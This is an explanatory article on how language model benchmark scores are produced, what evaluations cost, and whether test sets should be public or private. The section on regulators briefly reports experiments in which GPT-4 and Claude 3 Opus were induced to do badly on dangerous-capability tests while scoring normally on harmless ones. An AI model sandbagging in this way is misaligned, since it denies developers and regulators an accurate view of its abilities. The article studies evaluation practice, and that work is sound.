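# Trust, performance and price in language model evaluation: the trade-offs and how they are reported

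## What a benchmark score is, and the three things asked of it

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that takes in text and writes text in reply. Evaluators measure how well a model does something by running it through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A task is one question or assignment, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to repair in a program. The result is usually a percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they announce new models, and readers can easily take them as facts about the model itself, like a car's top speed.

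A benchmark score is the result of a procedure with many adjustable parts. The people who set up the procedure want a score that readers can believe and that shows the model at its best, and they want an evaluation they can afford. It is hard to get all three at once.

### One task, from prompt to percentage

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives a made-up example in which a model has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password field. The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, sends the model a prompt, the text describing the task. A model by itself can only reply with text, so to repair the program it also needs a scaffold. This is software that opens the files, makes the edits and runs the commands specified in the model's replies, then returns the results, repeating this until the model stops or reaches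 a limit.

Then a grader decides whether the work is right. Here two automatic tests try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value, and the attempt passes only if the program rejects both. In the simplest case, the harness records a 1 or a 0 for each task and averages them at the end. An attempt is one try at one task, and a run is one pass of one model through the whole benchmark.

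A grader can be code, a human expert or a second language model. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. A language model can grade open-ended work at scale, provided someone checks its grades against human ones. Graders should also check outcomes rather than an agent's account of them. If an agent says "Your flight has been booked", the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

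Even the averaging involves a choice, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model succeeds three times in four on every task. Its score on single attempts is 75%. If evaluators give the same model three attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, its score is about 98%. If they require all three to succeed, its score is about 42%. This measure of reliability is written pass^k, here with k = 3.

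A question-and-answer benchmark tests something close to the model alone, while the login task tests an agent, which, as Anthropic points out, means the model and the scaffold working together. The terms are used inconsistently, and many writers on agents say "harness" when they mean the scaffold.

### Tokens, and what they cost

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. OpenAI prices a request by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by their rate and adding the results. Cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and kept, has a separate rate.

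Caching matters for agents because a scaffold typically sends the whole record of the work back to the model at every step. If one attempt at a long task uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, it costs $20 at Fable 5.2's prices, $16 for input and $4 for output. If 1.8 million of the input tokens come from the cache, at $0.20 per million, the same attempt costs about $6, ignoring any fee for storing the text.

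Current models also work through a problem before they answer, and users can adjust how much they do this with a setting called reasoning effort. On GPT-6 Astra, it runs from "low" to "max". Higher effort doesn't change the price per token, but it can increase the number of tokens and therefore the bill. Reasoning effort is one part of the elicitation budget, the resources an evaluator allows for getting a model's best score. The other parts are tokens, attempts, tools and time spent tuning the prompt.

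### What goes into the number

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a score as depending jointly on the model, the harness, the elicitation budget, the tasks sampled and any contamination. Leaderboards publish only the model and the score, but each of the other factors can change the score by more than the gap between rival models.

The scaffold is the most striking case. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in the standard scaffold. These are leaderboard figures, so some other setting may have differed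 as well, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A scaffold can also hide differences between models. In the experiments in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), models tied when the scaffold performed every critical step and left them only templates to fill in. Their scores differed once they had to do everything themselves. However, some of the weakest models may then have failed at copying out the final records, and the score did not separate those failures from bad decisions.

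Simpler parts of the harness also affect scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a length limit can cut a response off before it reaches the answer, so that a model looks unable to do a task it was about to finish. Two versions of the code that extracts the final answer can also give different scores to identical text.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show the effect of the elicitation budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models submit more than one answer to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. Between the first submission and the last, the share solved rose by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right. The study, led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also shows why the sample of tasks matters.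 The team used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and left out the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and they warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones under the same names.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about the answers by some route other than the ability being tested. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions brought a fairly small model up to GPT-4's level. Keeping a held-out set of unpublished tasks prevents this kind of contamination but not every kind.

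Few readers see these details. Two coders reviewed model developers' documents and evaluation papers for Angulo and colleagues, and found the elicitation budget in 13% of them. The coders agreed only weakly, mostly because they differed on whether an item applied to a document, so the 13% is a rough figure, but even a much higher one would not be reassuring.

### Trust, performance and price

Trust is the reason a reader has to believe that a score means what its publisher claims. It depends on whether the score was calculated honestly and whether the benchmark measures the ability people care about. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that people care about a mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether a system can do mathematics. Trust also depends on whether the score is first-party, meaning reported by the model's developer,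 or third-party, meaning reported by anyone else.

Performance is the score itself.

Price can mean the cost of running the evaluation, which the evaluator pays, or the cost of using the model, which the customer pays for as long as they use it. An evaluator who gives a cheap model ten attempts at every task and hires experts to mark the answers may spend more than one who runs an expensive model once. Developers now compete on the cost of use. OpenAI, for example, advertises GPT-6 Astra as holding most of the "cost-efficiency frontier" on professional and coding evaluations. This frontier, more exactly called a cost-accuracy frontier, is the set of models or agents that no other beats on both cost and accuracy.

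Trust conflicts with price because a more certain result costs more to get. At $20 an attempt, running 100 tasks once costs $2,000, and running each task five times costs $10,000. The average score should be about the same, but the extra $8,000 pays for finding out how much the result varies by chance.

Performance conflicts with price because spending more on computing often raises the score, though by widely varying amounts. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, scores rose by about 12 points on average, with large differences between models. On SWE-bench Pro, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points. In half of the attempts behind these averages, the model was told when an answer was right, which is feedback few real users have. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was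 about 8 points.

Performance and trust conflict as soon as an evaluator starts to improve the prompt. If the evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result, part of the gain will be luck that does not carry over to new tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, lists this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities. As a starting point, it recommends tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting the score on the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looked at during tuning. The reported score is then usually lower, and also less precise because it rests on fewer tasks.

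The aims don't always conflict. Stating the scaffold, the reasoning effort and the token limit takes a few lines and doesn't change the score. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry, which takes no extra work and still shows readers which questions are open. A small trial run can catch a bug before the evaluator pays for the full evaluation. When an evaluation is meant to measure how much a model could do in capable hands, a bigger elicitation budget makes the score higher and the answer more believable, because a low score on a small budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

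### Who relies on scores, and what a wrong one costs them

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. These readers don't necessarily trust what they read. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment, and product teams often built their own tests. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the caution makes sense. A company that buys a model because of the 55.4% score above, and then runs it in a weaker scaffold, may get something closer to the 45.9%.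 Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which matched the accuracy measured beforehand.

Academic researchers were more content with public benchmarks as a measure of progress in their field. A wrong score leads them to waste effort. For example, if a gain came from the scaffold but everyone credits the model, money and people go to the wrong problem.

When developers are deciding whether a model is safe to release, the dangerous error is a score that understates the model's abilities. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden string. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so a developer who stopped much earlier would have underestimated all of them.

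Regulators face the same danger. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, lists the places where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including checks on the accuracy and security of high-risk systems and the decision whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". In that decision, a score that is too low lets a risky model avoid scrutiny, while one that is too high burdens a developer unnecessarily. A developer may therefore prefer a low score. The review describes experiments in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities without doing worse on tests of harmless ones.

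### The range of known faults

The same review gathers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks and sorts their complaints into nine groups, which overlap a good deal.

| Group of faults | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| Collecting, labelling and documenting the data | A model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was spotting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them |
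| Weak link between the test and the claimed ability | Fairness benchmarks left contested terms such as "stereotype" undefined |
| Neglect of social context and practical use | No benchmarks existed for the tasks where clinicians most wanted help |
| Narrow range | Most benchmarks cover only text, and safety tests are almost all in English |
| Commercial roots | Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors |
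| Gaming and contamination | GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems from before 5 September 2021 and not one of those added later |
| Standards set by habit | A benchmark can become standard because the model released alongside it became popular |
| Saturation, when the best models score too alike to tell apart | Models reach 100% and the test stops being informative |
| Unknown risks | A request to repeat the word "poem" forever made ChatGPT spill megabytes of its training data |

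The list shows how benchmarks can fail, but not how often they do. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critical paper, followed the citations outward, and kept only work whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks, so a benchmark that worked well had little chance of appearing. A separate review of 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences gives better evidence of frequency. It found a weakness in at least one area in almost every paper, according to The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*. That criterion is easy to meet, and a benchmark with one weakness may still be perfectly usable.

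An earlier study of 24 leading language model benchmarks, reported by Eriksson and colleagues, found that only four came with scripts for reproducing their results. No more than ten had repeated their evaluations or reported whether differences between scores were statistically significant.

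## Working out what an evaluation will cost

An evaluator can work out most of the bill before starting. When a company sells access to the model by the token, the sum is:

> tasks × attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + hardware + building and checking the tasks

Here "attempts" means attempts per task, and the token counts are averages for one attempt.

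*CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that do finance work for construction firms, has 40 tasks with five attempts at each. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the 200 attempts took about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, so the same number of tokens would cost about $57 ($49.50 for input and $7.50 for output). The whole test cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download and run.

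The $57 figure is correct only if Opus uses exactly as many tokens as DeepSeek did, which is unlikely. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, one model used about 70,000 tokens per task and another used 477,000. So an evaluator can't predict the bill from a price list alone and has to try the model on a few tasks first.

Prices and token counts can also move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, found that Astra used only a third as many tokens on a set of coding tests, so the bill was about the same (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The company found the reverse with Claude Fable 5.1, which cost 20% more per task than its predecessor even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached input by 75% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

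A cost estimate needs to count cached input separately. On GPT-6 Astra, reading a token from the cache costs 90% less than sending it fresh, while storing it there costs 25% more. On GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the cached price fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Some published cost figures omit the cache discount and so overstate what a careful evaluator would pay.

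### Grading, hardware and building the tasks

Grading can account for a large share of an evaluation's cost. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, collecting the answers cost about $1,812 and grading them about $1,131. The graders were language models that drew up marking criteria, checked sources and judged each round of the search, with another model to settle disagreements. They generated more than twice as many tokens as the models they were grading. The dollar figures are based on peak prices with no caching, so they are on the high side.

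Hardware adds to the cost when scoring takes a lot of computation. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents build simulated worlds from videos, and the harness runs each simulation to score it. Testing nine agents on 222 tasks cost about $9,700 in fees to model providers. Scoring also took 286 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The agents worked for a total of 1,044 hours, which would have been about six weeks if they had run one at a time.

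Published cost figures leave out building and checking tasks more often than any other expense. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, tested about 500 members of the public on the games in ARC-AGI-3 to find out how well people do on them. It paid $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each completed game, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If each person attended one session, the session fees alone were about $57,500.

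### A worked example

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A grader marks the work against 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of costs linked to the EvalEval Coalition, puts the cost of an attempt at $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1 as the agent. Grading by the smaller o3-mini costs $66 per paper. A run of all 20 papers costs $8,000 for the attempts and $1,320 for the grading, or about $9,300. Each attempt also takes 12 hours on a GPU, which adds about $360 for the 20 papers at the survey's rate of $1.50 an hour.

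Comparing six models with three runs each takes 18 runs. At $9,300 a run, that is about $168,000, assuming every model costs as much as o1. Both models are now old, so a current estimate for PaperBench can use the same method but needs new token counts.

The cost of a PaperBench run depends heavily on the grader. With o1 as the grader, marking would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 a run, which is twice the cost of the attempts. OpenAI also offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which costs about $4,200 a run. It saves money by never running the agent's code, so it doesn't test whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

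### What evaluations have cost

The table compares this sum with other costs. Most come from the EvalEval survey, and the others come from ARC Prize, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

| Evaluation | What one bill covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | One model on 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 in fees |
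| GAIA, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | One agent on 165 tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified, June 2026 | One of three leading models on 500 software repairs | $715 to $935 |
| Intelligence Index, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra on nine benchmarks | $3,013 |
| The Well | One new model design on 16 physics datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | o1-preview on 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
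| PaperBench, 2025 | o1 on 20 papers | About $9,300 |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra at one effort setting | $17,332 to $49,791 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, first report | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

HELM, from Stanford, was an early attempt to test many models in the same way. Testing its 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total, including the price the survey assigned to GPU time for the open models, which took 540 to 4,200 GPU hours each.

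The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) does something similar for agents, with shared scaffolds and central records of cost. Its 21,730 attempts cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each. The designers kept the cost down by using at most two scaffolds per benchmark and running each combination of model and scaffold once. Ndzomga later added up HAL's own records, after the leaderboard had grown, and got a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs. This total doesn't confirm the earlier one, although the EvalEval survey calls it an independent reproduction.

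A single figure can be misleading about the cost of running GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The median run on HAL cost $140, but people often quote the most expensive one, which cost $2,829 before any discount for caching. Costs vary with the model's price, the scaffold and the number of tokens allowed. Shi and colleagues list GAIA runs that used the same scaffold but ranged from $122 for GPT-5.5 to $1,305 for a Claude 5 model.

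### Why agents and training cost more

A question-and-answer test sends each question to the model once, but an agent's model must process a growing record again at every step. If an agent takes 45 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is 90,000 tokens long, but the model processes 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, for a total of about 2.07 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. This is why about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* were input.

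Reasoning increases the cost of output tokens. GPT-6 Astra generated 42 million of them on the Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks that Artificial Analysis combines into one score. At $50 per million, they cost $2,100, about 70% of the total cost of the evaluation. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 of the first reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 non-reasoning models.

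The cost also recurs during development. Shi and colleagues point out that a team may run a benchmark dozens of times while it adjusts an agent's prompt and scaffold. At the prices in the table, two dozen runs of SWE-bench Verified would cost $17,000 to $22,000.

Some benchmarks require the agent to train a model, or require the evaluator to train the model under test. The cost then depends on hardware hours, and limiting tokens does little to reduce it. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 competitions. These 1,800 hours account for about half of the $5,500 cost. The Well, which tests models of physical systems rather than language models, requires 960 GPU-hours to score one new design, because the evaluator trains it for 12 hours at each of five settings on 16 datasets. Shortening the training would lower the cost but change what the benchmark measures.

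### The bill for ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent bills are for ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes that the model saved. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

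With the standard harness, the model's best score was 62.7%, at the highest reasoning effort, and the run cost $26,098. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and the run cost $49,791. With the second harness, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and costs from $17,332 to $23,457, and the run without reasoning was again the most expensive. This is probably because a model that thinks less about each move needs more moves, and every move costs money. An evaluator who turns down the reasoning effort to save money may therefore pay more for a worse score.

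The 12 runs of one model on one benchmark cost about $358,000 in total, nearly nine times HAL's original bill. ARC Prize does not say who paid. Its *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, without a cost.

### Testing early or waiting

Prices fall so quickly that an evaluator can save a great deal by waiting, but waiting uses up the time to prepare for new abilities. Cottier (2025) explains why in a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, so a new ability tends to appear first at high cost. Testing for such abilities thoroughly and on time could cost millions of dollars a year. Soon afterwards the same ability becomes cheap to test, but by then it is also cheap to use.

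Cottier's estimates of the fall in price for a given level of performance run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, a range too wide to plan with. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. Recent cases suggest that a large fall can take only weeks. GPT-6.2 Sol, released about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, matched its score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

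An early test may seem poor value for money, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it earlier in 2026, at a cost of about $10,000. Many evaluators would have chosen to save their money and test again later. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September. Part of that jump may come from the harness, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% in the standard one, but even a rise to 62.7% would have been a large change in eight weeks.

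Cottier's argument is strongest when someone would act on the warning. A developer deciding whether a model's hacking skills make it unsafe to release can't wait for prices to fall, but a company choosing a model to summarize its meetings loses little by waiting. A warning can also be cheaper than a full evaluation. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a well-defended system, so the evaluator can spend heavily on a few hard tasks without running the whole benchmark.

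### Whether cost shuts out independent evaluators

According to the EvalEval survey, academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. If that is right, the companies that build the strongest models may become the only ones able to test them well. Ndzomga also describes the cost of agent evaluations as a barrier for independent researchers and small labs.

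Both use prices as evidence and do not count the evaluators who gave up, and the survey relies on the highest prices. On the seven HAL benchmarks for which Ndzomga lists costs, the median run cost between $22 and $276, and one agent could be run on all seven for about $790. Many university groups could afford that. The claim is much more convincing for the strongest models and for repeated runs. By the survey's calculation, running everything on HAL eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

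Inexpensive evaluations can still be useful. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of everyday tests that costs less than $50 to run on models from seven companies. Most of the team were interns at the Investigative Journalism Foundation, and Canadian public research grants paid for the work. The team ran the tests every day for two weeks in August 2026 and found that the top three models often swapped places, which a single test on release day could not have shown. But these are light tasks with short answers that a program can check, and the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would work for hours. Even these tests could cost up to $18,000 if run daily for a year.

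Testing cheaper models is another way to reduce the cost of an evaluation. On *EarthVerse*, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.5 for $44, while Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0 for $3,272. The calculation seems to charge all tokens at the output price, so the real bills may have been lower. Testing a cheaper model can be enough for a buyer who needs a model that is good enough, or for a researcher who needs a cheap trial run, but it doesn't show what the best models can do. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, which nobody could have guessed from Haiku's score.

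A grant or a government budget can pay for the expensive models too, but a single payment won't cover new releases for long. ARC Prize listed results for 20 releases between 2 September and 20 November 2026. An evaluator who wants to keep up needs monthly funding and the freedom to spend it within days of a release.

Whatever its budget, an evaluator can't test a model before release unless the developer gives it access, as Anthropic did when Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5.1 before the launch. If the access is free, it could solve both the cost and the timing problem, although Artificial Analysis doesn't say who paid for the tokens in this case. However, the developer chooses which evaluators get access and can stop inviting those whose results it dislikes. It may also choose what they test. Fable 5.1 came with a safety system that passed some requests to older models, which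 wrote about 4% of the output, so the score measures the combined system rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

Sharing results lets several groups use a run that only one of them paid for. According to the EvalEval survey, developers, academics, auditors and journalists all pay for much the same runs, because most publish a single percentage and withhold the detailed records that others could use. People with little money can do a lot with public records. Ndzomga's study uses only other people's runs. Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 records of agents at work and used them to train a program that predicts, partway through an attempt, whether the agent will succeed. Stopping at that point removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time.

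But shared records can't show how a new model will perform, and a predictor trained on old agents may be inaccurate for one that works in a new way. Someone still has to pay for the first run of each new model, and a reader who doubts the published record has to pay to repeat at least part of that run.

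## Choosing a public, private or regularly renewed test set

Readers need the same tasks to repeat an evaluation. But if the tasks are public, people collecting training data for the next model can download them too, which makes contamination likely. Evaluators therefore have to decide who sees the tasks and when, and they commonly use one of six arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Cost of building and upkeep | Whom the reader must trust |
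|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Mistakes and dishonesty by the evaluator, since anyone can inspect the tasks and repeat the run | Lowest; outsiders find errors for free | The developer, not to have trained on the tasks |
| Public questions, hidden answers | Copying of the answer key | Someone has to run a scoring service and limit submissions | The developer, not to have worked out the answers; the evaluator, to have a correct key |
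| Private tasks, published design | Training on the tasks | High; experts write the tasks and replace them as they leak | The evaluator, that the tasks match the published description |
| Fully private | Training on the tasks or tuning to the test's design | High, for the same reason | The evaluator, for nearly everything |
| Renewed by date | Training on the tasks, if they are newer than the model | Never stops; older models need retesting | The developer, about when the training data ends |
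| Generated afresh | Memorizing particular answers | A program to write, then almost nothing per task | Whoever wrote the program, unless it is public |

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) lists another option, a private test set that academic researchers can use. This lets some outsiders look for mistakes in the tasks, but it also means more people could leak them.

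Hiding only the answers is now a weak defense. A developer can pay experts, or run a strong model many times, to answer the published questions and then train on the results. If submissions are unlimited, someone can also work out the hidden answers by changing a few at a time and watching the score.

Many models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator with a private test set has to send the questions there. The developer may promise not to keep them, and may well honor that promise, but the evaluator can't check. The organizers of a 2026 event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, wrote that private benchmarks make contamination "impossible by design", since a model can't be trained on questions it has never been given. For these models, that is true only if the developer doesn't keep the questions.

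Maintaining a regularly renewed test set can cost more than writing the original tasks. Suppose one expert takes two hours to write a task and another takes an hour to check it, both at $100 an hour. A set of 500 tasks then costs $150,000, and replacing a fifth of them every three months adds $120,000 a year. Renewal also makes scores from different months hard to compare, so the evaluator has to retest older models. At SWE-bench Verified's $715 to $935 a run, retesting ten models every month would cost about $86,000 to $112,000 a year.

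Generating tasks with a program avoids most of the cost of writing them. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, some people always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from what they say. A program can create any number of these puzzles and solve each one by trying every combination of truth-tellers and liars, only 64 for six people. But few tasks that people care about can be generated this way. A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which would raise its score without making it better at much else.

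### The case for private content and a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators should hide a benchmark's content and publish its design. They use "content" to mean the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that turns the marks into a score. The design describes the ability the benchmark measures and gives evidence that its scores reflect that ability.

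Truong and colleagues draw on economics to argue for secrecy. The evaluator first chooses a test, and the developer then decides what to train for. A developer that knows the exact test may find that training for it is the easiest way to a high score, but one that knows only which ability the test covers has to improve the model more broadly. They cite an economic model in which an employer rewards several kinds of work and announces that one of two sets of weights will apply, without saying which. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across every kind of work. Truong and colleagues accept that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can be better when people respond to known criteria by really improving.

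A test's design should be public so that outsiders can check whether it measures what it is supposed to. A benchmark presented as a measure of general intelligence might mostly test coding and recall. This proposal is based on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

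Truong and colleagues admit that secrecy is easier to keep for the SAT than for a language model benchmark, because a student remembers only a few questions afterward, while a developer receives an exact copy of every one. Their example of NIST's face recognition test is closer to what evaluators need, because companies submit their software to NIST and the test images stay there. Developers of the strongest language models rarely hand over their models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of such a model to keep a benchmark secret.

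Content and design are also hard to separate. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, which they think should be private, but they also want scoring criteria published so that readers can see where a score comes from. Their concern is with cases like Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, because developers can tune their models to its known ranking formula. For most benchmarks, publishing the rule seems clearly better. Readers can't interpret a score of 60% without knowing whether partly correct answers count, and knowing this gives developers little advantage.

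### What an outsider can check

With a well-documented private benchmark, an outsider can check whether the stated ability is the relevant one, whether there are enough tasks, and whether the harness and elicitation budget were reasonable. They can also compare its ranking of models with rankings from other tests. But these checks all rely on the evaluator's description of the tasks, which won't reveal that the answer key is wrong or that half the tasks are near copies of each other.

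Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards show the problem with private test sets. The company explains its methods and has experts write and review the tasks. But Truong and colleagues point out that researchers can't reproduce the results, study the errors on particular tasks or confirm that no model has seen the tasks. Confirming this is more important because Scale AI also sells training data to developers.

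The loss is considerable, because many public benchmarks have faults. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous tasks or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Only four of the 60 were private, so at least 36 of the faulty ones were public. Private benchmarks may have just as many faults, but a wrong answer is much easier to document when anyone can read the question.

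An evaluator who keeps a test set private can still allow some outside scrutiny by publishing tasks once they are retired. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open practice set made of retired questions and a fresh hidden set for the official scores, with published statistics on the hidden set's topics and difficulty. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, uses a similar split between public feedback and a hidden final test. Publishing old tasks and replacing them with new hidden ones seems the best default for a benchmark with steady funding. A company that tests models only for its own use can keep its tasks private without losing trust, because the people who rely on the score can read the tasks.

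### Whether private benchmarks stay useful for longer

Benchmarks also wear out through saturation. Akhtar and colleagues define it strictly: the differences between the top models are too small to be statistically reliable, and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark allows. In practice they measure only how tightly the top five scores bunch together, because the true ceiling is usually unknown. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of tasks, the calculation is:

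> SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]
>
> R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE
>
> saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE estimates how large a gap could arise by chance, and R is the actual gap divided by SE. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with SE. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth best was 98.2%. SE is about 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

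Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high. That number depends heavily on the formula. The usual formula divides by the number of problems, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. This treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 problems. With the usual formula, its index would be about 0.14, which counts as low. When the team applied the usual formula to all 60, only 18% stayed in the same band out of five, although the benchmarks' ranking by saturation changed little.

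Akhtar and colleagues found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and four private ones of similar age. They conclude that evaluators should not rely on hidden tasks alone to keep a benchmark useful. The study can't show that secrecy is ineffective against contamination.

The index doesn't measure whether scores are inflated. If five models that would score between 60% and 75% on unseen tasks have all trained on the answers, they may all score 98% or 99%, and the index will be high. Five models that have mastered the subject would produce the same scores and the same index on a secret test. If only one model has trained on the answers, it may score far above the others, which makes the benchmark look less saturated.

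The study also included only four private benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated and secrecy cut the chance to a quarter, two or more of the four private ones would still be saturated about 26% of the time.

The study also recommends using more tasks, since larger benchmarks had lower indices. This partly follows from the formula, because SE shrinks as n grows, but the advice is still sensible because a larger test can detect smaller differences. Regular renewal is recommended too, but it doesn't guarantee a low index. LiveBench, whose maintainers update its questions regularly, had an index of 0.99 because the top models' scores were almost equal, even though scores of about 79% left room for improvement.

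### A dated collection and a cheap daily test

LiveCodeBench is a test set of programming problems that its maintainers regularly renew. They collect problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and record when each one appeared, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after the model's training data ends. Comparing a model's scores on older and newer problems also gives a rough test for contamination, as with GPT-4 on programming problems from before and after September 2021.

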